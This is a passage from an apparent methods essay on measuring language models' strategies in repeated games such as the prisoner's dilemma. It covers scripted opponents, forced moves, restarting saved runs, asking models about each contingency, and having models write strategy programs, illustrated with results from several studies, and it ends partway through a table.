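| Reach probability | Plays for a 95% chance of seeing it once | Average plays for 100 observations |
| --- | --- | --- |
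| 1 in 10 | 29 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 100,000 |

Seeing a contingency once shows that it can happen but gives little evidence about the model's policy there. If a contingency has a reach probability of 1 in 1,000 and the model does something harmful in one out of ten visits to it, the harmful act occurs on average once in 10,000 plays. An evaluator would need about 30,000 plays to have a 95% chance of seeing it. A contingency that hasn't turned up in 3,000 plays could still have a reach probability of about 1 in 1,000.

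Reach probability is the probability that the model makes the moves that lead to the contingency, multiplied by the probability that the opponent's moves and chance events also lead there. In Anwar and Georgalos's games without chat, the human was almost always the first to defect. Their percentages imply that GPT-5.2 defected first in one of 378 games. It was therefore easy to observe what the model does after its opponent defects first, but there was almost no evidence of what it does after defecting first itself. At that rate, an evaluator would need about 1,130 games for a 95% chance of seeing at least one more case.

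### Scripted opponents

A scripted opponent can raise the second factor to 1. Suppose an evaluator wants to see how a model responds to a first betrayal in round four, and the model cooperates 99% of the time until then. An opponent programmed to cooperate three times and then defect produces this situation in 0.99^4, or 96%, of games. But if the evaluator wants to see what the model does after betraying a cooperative partner in round four, even the best script produces that situation in only 0.99^3 × 0.01, or about 1%, of games.

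The largest study with scripted opponents is by Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*. It covered 25 models from seven developers and 38 games, with thirteen scripts for the prisoner's dilemma, including tit-for-tat, grim trigger and programs that always cooperate, always defect or choose at random. Sixteen of the models also played each other. The prompts gave the full history and the total number of rounds, and the names of the options varied at random. Across the cooperation games, some models' rates of cooperation were:

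| Model | After the opponent cooperated | After the opponent defected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |

These differences are large enough to matter to anyone who uses the models as negotiators. A fit to the usual candidate strategies would also have missed Llama's tendency to cooperate more after a defection. But the rates don't support all of Affonso's labels. He classes Claude Opus 4.6 as close to tit-for-tat and Gemini 3 Flash as a grudge-holder, like grim trigger, because Gemini cooperates even less after a defection. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger both defect immediately after a defection, so that rate can't be used to distinguish them. They differ when an opponent defects and then returns to cooperating, but the table averages those rounds with rounds in which nobody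 had ever defected.

In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten. A memory-1 strategy can't produce that pattern, because its choices depend only on the previous round's moves and not on the round number. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in round ten, which Affonso takes as a sign that it may value cooperation for its own sake. The evidence for that conclusion is weaker, because a model that just copied its opponent's last move would also cooperate in round ten whenever its opponent had cooperated in round nine. The rate of last-round cooperation with opponents who had cooperated throughout would be better evidence. Claude and the other eight frontier models played each script only once per game, so there is little data on any single contingency.

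Fontana and colleagues used random opponents instead. Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 played 100 games of 100 rounds against opponents that cooperated with a fixed probability, which the researchers varied from 0 to 1. Such an opponent keeps both cooperating and defecting, whatever the model does. According to the fitted strategies, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 switched from grim trigger to unconditional cooperation once the opponent cooperated more than about 60% of the time, while Llama 3 stayed with grim trigger throughout.

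The evidence for grim trigger is weaker than it might seem from 10,000 rounds per setting, because even a long game can contain few rounds that distinguish it from always defecting. Against an opponent that cooperates half the time, grim trigger cooperates for two rounds on average and then defects for the remaining 98, exactly as a player who always defects would. If the opponent cooperates 90% of the time, the two strategies still differ in only about ten rounds.

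The length of the record also affected Llama 2's play. Against an opponent that always defected, the model began defecting within about ten rounds. When it could see the whole history, it gradually returned to cooperating, and it cooperated fully after round 50. When it could see only the last ten rounds, it kept defecting. Fontana and colleagues used the ten-round record from then on because it produced the sensible response. That is reasonable for studying how a model plays when it can follow the game, but an evaluator who cares about behaviour in long conversations would want to keep the full history, since that is where the model's play went wrong.

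A script may also be easy to recognise. About three-quarters of the explanations that Payne and Alloui-Cros sampled discussed the opponent's behaviour or type, and sometimes the model worked out which program it was facing. When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 that its opponent would defect once and cooperate otherwise, GPT-4 defected in every round. If a model recognises a script, the evaluator measures how the model treats a predictable program, which may be very different from how it treats a person. Scripts that play normally until the round of interest should reduce this problem.

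### Forced moves

The software can override some of the model's moves to reach contingencies that depend on moves the model rarely makes. Suppose it replaces each move with a coin toss 5% of the time. A model that would otherwise cooperate then defects with probability 2.5% per round, and 22% of ten-round games will contain at least one defection, compared with one game in 378 for GPT-5.2 without overrides. The evaluator has to leave the forced moves out when fitting strategies, or the method will count them as the model's errors.

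It is difficult to decide whether to tell the model that moves sometimes change at random. Stating this in the rules makes it a different game, and GPT-4's response to being told about mistakes shows that this can change the policy. If the rules don't mention it, the model chooses "cooperate" and then reads that it defected. If its earlier answers or reasoning are still in its context, it can notice the contradiction. It might assume an error, suspect a test, or play on as though it had meant to defect. Only the last of these shows the evaluator what the model does after choosing to defect.

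### Restarting a saved run

An evaluator can also save everything in the model's context at some point and resume from there as often as needed. If a contingency that arises in about 1 in 1,000 plays has turned up once, restarting from it a hundred times gives a hundred choices, which would otherwise take about 100,000 plays. Safety evaluators can use restarts to replay an incident with one detail changed. If the model was working with files or other tools, the saved state has to include those too.

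However, the hundred choices all follow the same history, so they give a good estimate of what the model does at that exact point but may be a poor guide to similar points. If the saved game had an unusually friendly opponent, every restart has one too. Ten restarts from each of ten saved games would usually be more informative than a hundred from one, although finding ten such games takes ten times as long.

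Typing out a history avoids the search and comes close to asking the model about one hypothetical situation at a time. Whether a model treats a history it didn't produce as its own depends partly on the format. In Akata and colleagues' procedure, the model reads the record as text in a new prompt each round. If an evaluator invents a record with the same moves, the prompt is identical, so the model can't respond differently except by chance. The tournament in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) instead supplied past rounds as chat messages. If those messages contain the model's own words and reasoning, an invented history that omits them or imitates them badly gives the model a different context.

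Even if the imitation is perfect, a model that reads that it betrayed a loyal partner may infer that it is playing ruthlessly in this game and continue that way, or it may try to make amends. Either response is part of its complete policy, but it predicts behaviour in actual play only if the model sometimes reaches that situation through its own moves. The models in these tournaments continued from games they had really played, so the results don't show how much an invented past would change their next move.

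An evaluator can test whether invented histories change a particular model's behaviour. They can collect games in which the model reached some contingency unaided and restart each one several times from that point. They can then type the same moves into new conversations, without the model's original words, and compare the next moves. A difference larger than the noise floor would mean that the invented histories have an effect. The test works only for contingencies the model sometimes reaches by itself, so applying the result to those it never reaches still takes some judgement.

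## Asking a model what it would do in each situation

An evaluator can cover a whole policy by asking about invented histories, if the histories are short enough. A memory-1 strategy, which depends only on the previous round, takes five questions. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) put these questions to Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B. A researcher can use the answers to calculate how the model would do against any opponent. Suzuki and Arita had already asked Llama 2 about every possible two-round history, fifty times each, for a simulation of evolving agents. The five models in the 2026 paper are now more than a year old, so the procedure matters more here than the results.

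### Five questions, fifty times each

In each query, Pal and colleagues described a game with "another agent" over "several rounds". They called the options L and R and avoided words like "cooperate" and "defect". If both players chose L, each got 3 points, and if both chose R, each got 1. If they differed, the one who chose R got 5 and the other got nothing, so L was the cooperative choice. The researchers then stated what both players had done in the previous round, announced a new round, and asked for a single character with no explanation. For the opening move, they said that this was the first round. They sent each version as 50 separate queries.

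A memory-1 strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating:

(p_0, p_LL, p_LR, p_RL, p_RR)

The first number is for the opening round. The others are for the four outcomes of the previous round, with the model's own move written first, so p_LR applies when the model cooperated (L) and the other player defected (R). Gemini chose L in 41 of 50 opening queries, in all 50 after mutual cooperation, in none after only the other player defected, in 1 after only Gemini defected, and in 21 after mutual defection. Dividing by 50 gives (0.82, 1, 0, 0.02, 0.42). The 95% confidence interval is 0.69 to 0.90 for the first number, 0 to 0.07 for the third, and 0.29 to 0.56 for the last.

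It isn't clear what these fractions measure, because Pal and colleagues set the temperature to zero for every model except GPT-5, which they ran at high reasoning effort. If a temperature of zero had removed all randomness, the other four models would have given the same answer all 50 times. Gemini's 41 out of 50 reflects whatever randomness remained, and it could differ a lot from how often Gemini cooperates at the temperature people normally use. Claude's 50 identical answers are also weaker evidence of a firm policy than they would be at an ordinary temperature.

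GPT-5 cooperated in 27 of 50 queries after exploiting the other player, probably because its reasoning reached different conclusions on different runs, not because it decided to randomise. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) asked six newer models to choose one letter with a stated probability and another letter otherwise. Without a random-number tool, the three frontier models (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash) picked the likelier letter in all but 6 of 2,880 answers when the probabilities were unequal. If GPT-5 is similar, a decision to cooperate 54% of the time would have led it to cooperate in all 50 queries.

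The order of the options may also matter. In a game where the payoffs gave no reason to prefer either option, each of the frontier models Foster tested chose the one listed first in at least 348 of 360 replies. In Pal and colleagues' prompt, L came first and always meant cooperation, and they report no runs with the labels exchanged. A preference for the first option can't explain the many cases in which models always chose R, but it could have affected close results like Gemini's 21 out of 50. In a one-round version of the game, Llama chose L in all 50 queries, while Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never did. Without runs that exchange the labels, it's unclear whether Llama was cooperating or just choosing L.

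### The policies the answers add up to

The table shows how many times out of 50 each model cooperated, with the named strategy that Pal and colleagues considered closest.

| Model | Opening | Both cooperated | Other exploited it | It exploited other | Both defected | Closest strategy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | Forgiver |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 | Win-stay, lose-shift |
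| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Grim trigger |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 27 | 50 | Forgiver |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 | Generous tit-for-tat |

Forgiver defects only after a round in which it cooperated and the other player defected. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move if that earned 3 or 5 points and switches otherwise. Generous tit-for-tat copies the other player's last move but sometimes cooperates after a defection. Only the labels for Claude and GPT-4o are exact. Gemini chose to cooperate 21 times out of 50 after mutual defection, which is slightly closer to grim trigger's 0 than to win-stay, lose-shift's 50.

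Pal and colleagues then checked whether each policy is a Nash equilibrium against itself, meaning that no other policy would earn more against it than a copy of it does. In an endless game where only the long-run average payoff counts, all five passed and eventually settled into full cooperation with their copies. When the game had a 1% chance of ending after each round, and so lasted about 100 rounds on average, only GPT-4o and Llama passed.

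Claude failed by a tiny margin. Consider an opponent that always defects against Forgiver. It gets 5 points in round one. Claude then defects, so it gets 1. After that mutual defection Claude cooperates again, and the opponent gets another 5. If the game ends after each round with probability w, and we weight each round by the chance of reaching it, the opponent's average is

(5 + (1 − w)) / (1 + (1 − w)) = (6 − w) / (2 − w)

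In the endless game this is exactly 3, the same as cooperating earns. With w = 0.01 it is 3.01, so defecting earns slightly more. GPT-5 fails for the same reason. Gemini fails because two copies playing each other sometimes start with a defection and take a while to recover. They average 2.96 points per round, while Claude's policy averages 2.98 against Gemini.

Some of these classifications depend on probabilities being exactly 0 or 1, which 50 answers can't establish. If GPT-4o cooperated 99% of the time after mutual cooperation, it would still have a 60% chance of answering L all 50 times. But if two copies played each other, there would be a 2% chance each round that at least one defected, so their cooperation would last about 50 rounds on average. Since GPT-4o otherwise plays grim trigger, neither would ever cooperate again, and each would average 1 point per round in an endless game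 instead of 3.

### Changing the rules or adding a sentence

Cooperation is harder to sustain when the game is likely to end soon, because players have less time to reward or punish each other. Pal and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt giving the chance that the game ends after each round as 1%, 10%, 20% or 50%. As that chance rose, GPT-5 sensibly cooperated less often after exploiting the other player, in 43, 42, 39 and 9 of 50 queries respectively. Claude gave the same answers at all four values. By the formula above, an opponent that always defects would average 3.67 points against it at 50%. Llama had been fairly forgiving when the prompt mentioned no probability, but with the sentence added it played grim trigger, or very nearly, at all four values.

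Two tables in the paper's supplement give different figures for Gemini and GPT-4o in this experiment. When the game had a 1% chance of ending, GPT-4o cooperated after mutual defection in 17 of 50 queries (34%) according to one table and 82% of the time according to the other. In both tables, Gemini opens with cooperation less often as the probability of ending rises, so that finding seems safe.

In another set of queries, mutual cooperation gave each player 10 points, and a player always gained x points by switching from cooperation to defection. As x rose from 0 to 9, Gemini went from always opening with cooperation to doing so in 5 of 50 queries. After exploiting the other player, GPT-5 went from cooperating in all 50 queries to cooperating in 11. Claude answered as Forgiver throughout. An opponent that always defects against Forgiver alternates between 10 + x and x points, for an average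 of 5 + x, so defecting scores higher than cooperating once x is above 5, and at x = 9 the opponent would average 14. Llama's answers followed no clear pattern. After the other player exploited it, it cooperated in 50 queries at x = 0, 5 at x = 5 and 47 at x = 10.

One-sentence additions to the prompt had the largest effects. The table shows how many times out of 50 each model opened with cooperation.

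| Added instruction | Claude | Gemini | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50 | 41 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Play like a pro | 50 | 42 | 49 | 50 | 50 |
| Maximise its own points | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Outscore the other player | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50 |
| Take every advantage of the other player | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 11 |
| Be a saint | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

When told to be saints, all the models except Llama cooperated in every situation. Llama still always defected after the other player exploited it. Telling the models to "play like a pro" hardly affected their opening moves, but it cut Claude's cooperation from 50 to 5 in the situation where Claude had exploited the other player.

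The instruction to maximise points is the most informative. The original prompt already defined the models' reward as their total points, yet adding this instruction changed Claude and GPT-4o from always opening with cooperation to never doing so. A separate system prompt included the instruction "Follow specified goals", but the original version specified none. The original table may therefore show what the models do without a stated goal. An evaluator studying an agent with a particular job should include that job in the prompt.

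### Showing two rounds instead of one

The five numbers exactly describe a model that is told about only one previous round, because it has no other information to use. But a model in a real game usually gets much more information. Pal and colleagues tested how much one extra round matters by describing the previous two, which takes 21 questions: one for the opening, four for round two, and sixteen for later rounds.

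Claude's answers changed the most. When the prompt showed one round, in which Claude had exploited the other player, it cooperated in all 50 queries. When the prompt showed an earlier round as well, Claude cooperated in all 50 queries if the other player had exploited it in that earlier round, so that its own defection was retaliation. It never cooperated after the other three earlier outcomes, including the two in which the other player had cooperated.

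This matters in play. Suppose an opponent defects twice and then cooperates for good. Claude's two sets of answers imply these moves:

| Round | Opponent | Claude, shown one round | Claude, shown two rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| 2 | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| 3 | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| 4 | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| 5 onwards | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |

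Claude forgives the opponent in round three when it can see one round, but when it can see two, it plays a strategy called Forgiver that exploits a cooperative partner indefinitely. Seeing two rounds also makes Claude harder to exploit. An opponent that always defects gets 5, 1 and 1 in repetition, an average of 2.33 per round. Claude's two-round policy is a Nash equilibrium in a very long game. Nobody has tested what Claude does in these situations when it can see the whole game.

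GPT-5's choices also depended on the extra round. When the prompt showed only one round, in which the other player exploited it, GPT-5 never cooperated. When the prompt also showed that GPT-5 had exploited the other player in the round before, it cooperated in 46 of 50 queries, as though accepting the retaliation.

Longer histories may also change how a model reasons. *The Memory Curse* (2026) gives an example from the traveller's dilemma, a game in which each player can gain by slightly undercutting the other. When Llama 4 Scout was given the last two rounds, its reasoning addressed whether undercutting would provoke retaliation in the next round. When given 80 rounds, it described a stable pattern of cooperation that undercutting would disrupt.

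An evaluator can't extend the table very far, because covering up to n previous rounds takes 1 + 4 + … + 4^n contingencies, or (4^(n+1) − 1)/3.

| Previous rounds shown | Contingencies | Queries at 50 each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 | 250 |
| 2 | 21 | 1,050 |
| 3 | 85 | 4,250 |
| 4 | 341 | 17,050 |
| 9 (all of a ten-round game) | 349,525 | 17.5 million |

Pal and colleagues made about 40,000 queries for their whole study. Showing four rounds to the same five models would take about 85,000 queries for a single version of the game.

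A rule in words is much shorter than a table, but it can be ambiguous. In an example from *Simulating Human Strategic Behavior* (2024), a model playing the proposer in a five-round ultimatum game planned to offer 50 cents, drop to 40 if the responder accepted "several offers in a row", and add 10 cents after a rejection. It followed the plan, lowering its offer after three acceptances. The plan covered rejections, which never happened in that game, but left unclear whether "several" meant two or three. A policy written as code must specify such details.

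### What ten rounds of play added

Pal and colleagues also had the models play each other. Each model played every other model and a copy of itself once, making a set of 15 games. They ran the set twice, telling the models in one set that the game would last at least ten rounds and in the other that it would last exactly ten. Each round's prompt listed all earlier moves.

In the games without a known end, every model cooperated in every round. This agrees with the tables but tests only the opening move and the response to mutual cooperation. The games did not test the other three numbers, which account for nearly all the differences between the models, so GPT-4o's grim trigger and Claude's Forgiver produced identical records.

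When the models knew that round ten was the last, GPT-5 defected in that round in all five of its games, and no other model defected at all. GPT-5 had chosen to cooperate in all 50 queries that asked for its move after mutual cooperation. This isn't a stated-acted gap, because none of those queries mentioned a last round, and a memory-1 table has no separate entry for one. GPT-5's opponents had no chance to respond to its defections, so the 30 games and 600 moves include six defections (two of them in GPT-5's game against itself) but no reactions to a defection.

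Claude and GPT-4o cooperated in the last round, even though they always defected when the game was played only once. For a player who cares only about points, the two situations are the same, because the opponent has no later round in which to punish a defection. Pal and colleagues call this a failure to exploit the opponent. The models may instead have been reciprocating the opponent's cooperation in the previous nine rounds. Or, having to answer with one letter, they may not have connected the round number at the end of the prompt with the length of the game given near the beginning.

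Gemini opened with cooperation in 41 of 50 queries and in every game it played, which is very weak evidence that its play contradicts its table. It played only five of the 15 games in each set. Counting both sides of the game against its copy, it made six opening moves per set, or twelve in all. If it cooperates 82% of the time, the chance of six cooperative openings is 0.82^6, or 30%, and the chance of twelve is 0.82^12, or 9%. Pal and colleagues repeated the opening query for their two-round experiment, and Gemini cooperated in 45 of 50. Combining the two runs gives a rate of 86% and a 16% chance of twelve cooperative openings.

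The prompts also differed in the length they gave, which was ten or at least ten rounds in the games and "several" in the queries. This difference could matter, because Gemini's opening moves varied widely with the stated chance of the game ending. An evaluator could easily settle the question by sending the opening prompt from the games another 50 times, since it contains no history and needs no opponent.

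Gemini's opening move matters because Pal and colleagues also used the tables to calculate tournament results. In these calculations, Gemini occasionally defects in the first round and GPT-4o retaliates permanently, which lowers Gemini's average against it to 2.59 points over roughly 100 rounds. In both games they actually played, the two models cooperated throughout and averaged 3 points.

### One sheet or separate questions

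Pal and colleagues asked each model one question at a time, without showing it the others, and assembled the answers into a table themselves. They describe this procedure as eliciting strategies directly, although no model stated a strategy. The prompt also presented the previous round as something that had happened rather than as a hypothetical.

The usual strategy method puts every contingency on one sheet. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of answers from more than 2,000 people, includes a question in this format that asks them to accept or reject each of six ways of dividing $5. Researchers have questioned language models about each contingency separately since at least 2022, when *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* put each of eleven ultimatum offers in its own prompt.

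A model that fills in a whole sheet can take its earlier answers into account. Suppose a model accepts offers of $3, $4 and $5 with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. If an evaluator asks about each offer once in separate conversations, there is a 30% chance that the model will accept one offer and reject a larger one, even though there is nothing wrong with its policy. On a single sheet, the model could notice and correct the inconsistency. But consistent answers on one sheet may also hide how uncertain the model is. The evaluator would have to repeat the whole sheet in new conversations to see whether the lowest offer the model accepts changes.

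There is good evidence that a model's earlier answers affect its later ones. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) gave 22 open-weight models pairs of yes/no questions on the same topic, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is physically demanding. He fixed the first answer as either Yes or No and measured how this changed the second. The two conversations differed only in that one token, so it must have caused any change. The first answer shifted later ones in all 22 models, though not always towards the same reply. In one small Qwen model, changing only the system prompt reversed how the model's internal circuitry used the earlier answer. The study tested opinions rather than moves in a game, but a model given a list of situations also answers related questions in a row.

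The order of the questions can therefore also affect the answers. In *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026), Gemini answered a 36-item questionnaire in one go while playing each of 1,141 people. Repeating the questionnaire in the same order changed up to 14% of the answers to a question, and shuffling the order changed up to 32%. The 14% is random variation between runs, and the rest is presumably the effect of order.

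Asking a model about the same situation repeatedly in one conversation distorts the probabilities of its choices. When Foster showed models their previous choices and told them to pick each letter half the time, five of the six models switched letters at least 80% of the time. Gemma 4 picked each letter exactly five times in all 48 of its ten-choice sequences. Ten fair coin tosses split evenly only about a quarter of the time.

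Separate questions avoid these effects. They also resemble play in that each presents one situation, such as a defection, without listing everything else that might have happened. But a sheet resembles play in another way, because the model's earlier choices are in its context. If a model tends to stick to what it has already said or done, separate questions will not reveal this.

Answers to separate prompts can also be consistent. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* named both players in each prompt and used the names to check whether responders who were more likely to accept one offer were also more likely to accept another. The correlations were all above 0.9 among offers of $1 to $4 and among offers of $6 to $9, although each prompt contained only one offer.

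No published study seems to have compared a joint sheet, separate questions and live play of the same game in the same language models, as Hu and colleagues compared methods in people. The closest is a survey experiment in *QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025). *QSTN* had ten models answer as each of 7,530 Americans, rating that person's feelings towards 16 social groups from 0 to 100. It compared three formats, in which the models answered all the questions in one prompt, one after another in the same conversation, or each in a new conversation.

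The method barely affected the average distance between a model's answers and the real person's. For Llama 3.3 70B, the distance was 17.7 points with one prompt and 17.9 with new conversations. With the single prompt, that model also reproduced the spread of answers within demographic groups about 8% better and took less than half as long to run. Some of the smaller models did better with one of the other two methods. Kreutner and colleagues recommend the single prompt as a default for large surveys. But they measured how well the models imitated people, so the results don't show which method best predicts what a model itself will do.

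## Asking a model to write its policy as a program

A short program can specify a move after every possible history of a long game, which questions about one history at a time can't do. Code for tit-for-tat, for example, covers even the histories nobody thought to ask about. A language model needs two calls to write such a program, while the students who wrote programs for Selten's market game spent a semester on them.

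In the first call, the model reads the rules of the game and describes a strategy in words. In the second, the same model turns the description into a function that takes the history so far and returns a move. The researcher checks that the code runs, and the program then makes every move without consulting the model. The program is therefore a binding policy, and people can read or test it before using it.

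Willis, Du and Leibo (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Lead to Cooperation*, used this procedure with GPT-4o for a prisoner's dilemma of 1,000 rounds. The number of possible histories in such a game has 602 digits. They asked for whole strategies partly because models choosing one move at a time can miss simple patterns, such as an opponent that copies their moves. Many of GPT-4o's strategies included functions for detecting such patterns, up to a fixed length.

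The researchers asked for aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, using three kinds of prompt. With the first, the model was given only the rules and the attitude. With the second, it also criticised and rewrote its strategy. With the third, it first wrote a strategy for a realistic scenario, such as a trade negotiation, and then converted it to the game. The model wrote 25 strategies for each combination of attitude and prompt, or 225 programs in total. All the programs from the same kind of prompt played each other in a tournament, which the researchers ran 20 times. The table shows the average points per round for the program named first. Each player gets 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection.

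| Prompt | Aggressive against aggressive | Cooperative against aggressive | Aggressive against cooperative | Cooperative against cooperative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rules and attitude only | 1.81 | 1.55 | 2.09 | 3.00 |
| With self-criticism | 2.20 | 2.53 | 2.57 | 2.99 |
| Scenario first | 1.65 | 2.08 | 2.29 | 2.82 |

With the plain prompt, an aggressive program does better against an aggressive opponent. With the other two prompts, the cooperative program does better against either kind of opponent. The model and the game were the same throughout, so the difference came from how the researcher asked for the policy. The neutral programs scored almost the same as the cooperative ones, which Willis and colleagues take as a sign that GPT-4o leans towards cooperation unless told otherwise.

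### Running the policy without the model

Once the code exists, running it takes almost no compute. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used this to study large groups in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They used three small models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, at low reasoning effort. Each prompt asked for a strategy described by one of eight words. Four were unselfish (altruistic, benevolent, collective, prosocial) and four were selfish (individualistic, opportunistic, self-interested, selfish). Each model wrote 128 programs per word for each of three games, 9,216 in total.

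The games lasted 20 rounds. In every round, each player cooperated or defected and then learned how many others had cooperated. In the public-goods game, the computer doubled the contributions and divided them equally among everyone. In the collective-risk game, everyone received a bonus if at least half the group contributed. In the third game, players took a smaller or larger harvest from a shared resource that grew back, like a forest.

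The researchers could check the whole policy by brute force if the game was short enough. In a four-player game, the number of other cooperators in a round is 0, 1, 2 or 3, so seven rounds contain 4^0 + 4^1 + … + 4^6 = 5,461 contingencies, and twenty rounds would contain about 367 billion. They ran each program through every possible sequence of opponents' moves 30 times, because some programs choose partly at random. The table gives the average cooperation rate over all contingencies in the seven-round game, first for the unselfish programs and then for the selfish ones.

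| Model | Public goods | Collective risk | Shared resource |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68%, 8% | 79%, 19% | 51%, 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 39%, 14% | 70%, 22% | 33%, 12% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 67%, 9% | 91%, 24% | 67%, 15% |

These averages are a poor guide to what happens in play, because an average over a complete policy counts every contingency equally, however rarely play reaches it. Of the 5,461 contingencies, 4,096 (75%) belong to the last round, when the selfish programs almost always defect. Gemini's selfish programs cooperated much more than the other models' in every earlier round of the public-goods game, but the average barely shows it. When groups of Gemini's selfish programs played each other, they earned a good total payoff, while groups mostly of GPT's selfish programs came close to the worst possible total.

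The programs also varied a lot. For Claude's unselfish public-goods programs, the average distance between two programs' lists of cooperation rates was 1.3 times what it would be for lists of random numbers between 0 and 1. Two such random numbers have an average squared difference of 1/6. If the programs never randomised, two of them would differ by 1 wherever they disagreed, so the fraction d of contingencies where they disagreed would satisfy

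√d ≈ 1.3 × √(1/6), which gives d ≈ 0.28

By the same calculation, two of Claude's selfish programs would disagree in about 8% of contingencies. Some of this variation comes from differences in prompt wording. In the shared-resource game, for example, all three models wrote programs closer to the selfish set than to the other unselfish ones when the prompt used the word "collective". Still, an evaluator who asks for one program gets one draw from a wide range of policies.

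Finally, the researchers simulated 512 users who each ran a program and tended to copy the model and attitude of users who earned more. Each user played at least four games in each of 2,000 generations, and the researchers ran the simulation 100 times. This required more than 8 billion moves for each game and group size, so having a model choose each one would be impractical. When users played in groups of 64, selfish programs took over. On a scale from 0% for the worst possible total payoff to 100% for the best, these groups ended at 4% in the public-goods game, 23% in the collective-risk game and 15% in the shared-resource game. Groups of four did much better, at 65%, 57% and 91%. Willis and colleagues present these results as a warning about risks, since real users don't choose software only by its payoff.

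### What the code contains

For the public-goods game, the researchers printed the most typical program for each model and attitude. GPT's selfish program shows that watching play can miss much of a policy. Against three opponents that always cooperate, it defects in the first two rounds, cooperates from round three to round 19, and defects in the last round. But if fewer than half of its opponents cooperate in two successive rounds, it defects for the rest of the game. When four copies play each other, they all defect in the first two rounds, which triggers this rule, so someone who watched only that game would conclude that the program always defects.

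The summary at the top of that program mentions "cooldowns" after rounds with little cooperation, which sounds temporary, but leaves out the permanent punishment. Suppose the other three players defect twice at the start, perhaps while working out the game, and then cooperate for seventeen rounds. The program keeps defecting. A model choosing each move might notice that the others were now cooperating, but the code has no rule for that. It isn't clear whether the permanent punishment was deliberate or an oversight.

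Gemini's typical unselfish program has a different problem. According to its summary, it stops cooperating when the number of cooperators falls below a threshold, which is two in a four-player game. The code counts only the opponents, so if the program and one opponent cooperate, it counts one cooperator and defects. The summary is unclear about whether the player counts itself, so the mismatch may be a translation error or loose wording.

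Willis and colleagues discarded programs that crashed and had the model translate the same description again, though this was rarely necessary. They kept programs that ran but contained strategic mistakes, because they wanted to measure what the model produces. That makes sense if the code will act for someone, but an evaluator who wants to know what policy the model intended can mistake a coding error for a preference. Translating each description several times and comparing the programs' moves would show how much of the result comes from the translation.

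Code does solve one problem with direct answers. Foster found that models are bad at choosing an option with a stated probability, but a program can call a random-number generator. Claude's typical unselfish program always cooperates if at least half of its opponents cooperated in the previous round. In a four-player game, it cooperates with probability 0.7 if one opponent did and 0.25 if none did. An evaluator can read these numbers directly from the code, whereas estimating them from play would take hundreds of observations.

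### Programs and direct choices by the same models

None of this shows whether a model would act the way its program does. The closest comparison is *PyGAAMAS*, a project from the French computer science laboratory LIRIS. It asked eight models both for single choices and for strategies in Python. The newest of these models date from early 2025, so the results are mainly useful as examples of how the two methods can disagree.

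In the dictator game, one player divides $100 and the other has no say. When asked directly, GPT-4.5 typically kept $50, but its program kept about $70. The other models' programs divided the money equally. Most of those models also typically kept $50 when asked directly, though Llama 3.3 and Mixtral kept $60.

The differences were larger in the ultimatum game. LIRIS offered each model $40 out of $100 and compared its typical answer with the rule in its program.

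| Model | Typical direct answer to $40 | Rule in the program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 | Accept | Accept $20 or more |
| Llama 3.3 | Accept | Accept $30 or more |
| Llama 3 | Accept | Accept $50 or more |
| Qwen3 | Accept | Accept $50 or more |
| Mistral Small | Reject | Accept $50 or more, and $25 to $49 at random |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reject | Accept $50 or more |

The programs that Llama 3 and Qwen3 wrote clearly don't match the models' choices. Both programs always reject an offer that the models usually accepted when they faced it. Mistral Small's program sometimes accepts an offer that the model usually rejected. DeepSeek-R1's row is doubtful, because LIRIS reports elsewhere that this model produced no valid code.

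The mismatches resemble what Blount and Bazerman found in people, who demanded more when they named a minimum than when they judged specific offers. A model writing an ultimatum program also has to name a minimum, and it may choose a round figure that sounds fair, such as half. But the evidence is thin. The "typical" answer is the median of 30, so a model that accepted 16 times out of 30 would count as accepting. LIRIS also seems to have examined only one program per model and setting, and Willis and colleagues' results suggest that a second program could have been quite different.

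LIRIS also told the models which preference to act on and gave them four ways to divide some money. The dictator and the recipient could get $500 and $100 (the egoistic choice), $100 and $500 (altruistic), $400 and $300 (utilitarian, with the largest total), or $325 each (egalitarian). Programs by GPT-4.5, Llama 3.3, Llama 3, Mistral Small and the 7B version of DeepSeek-R1 always picked the right option. The same models made many mistakes when they chose directly:

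| Model | Egoistic | Altruistic | Utilitarian | Egalitarian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
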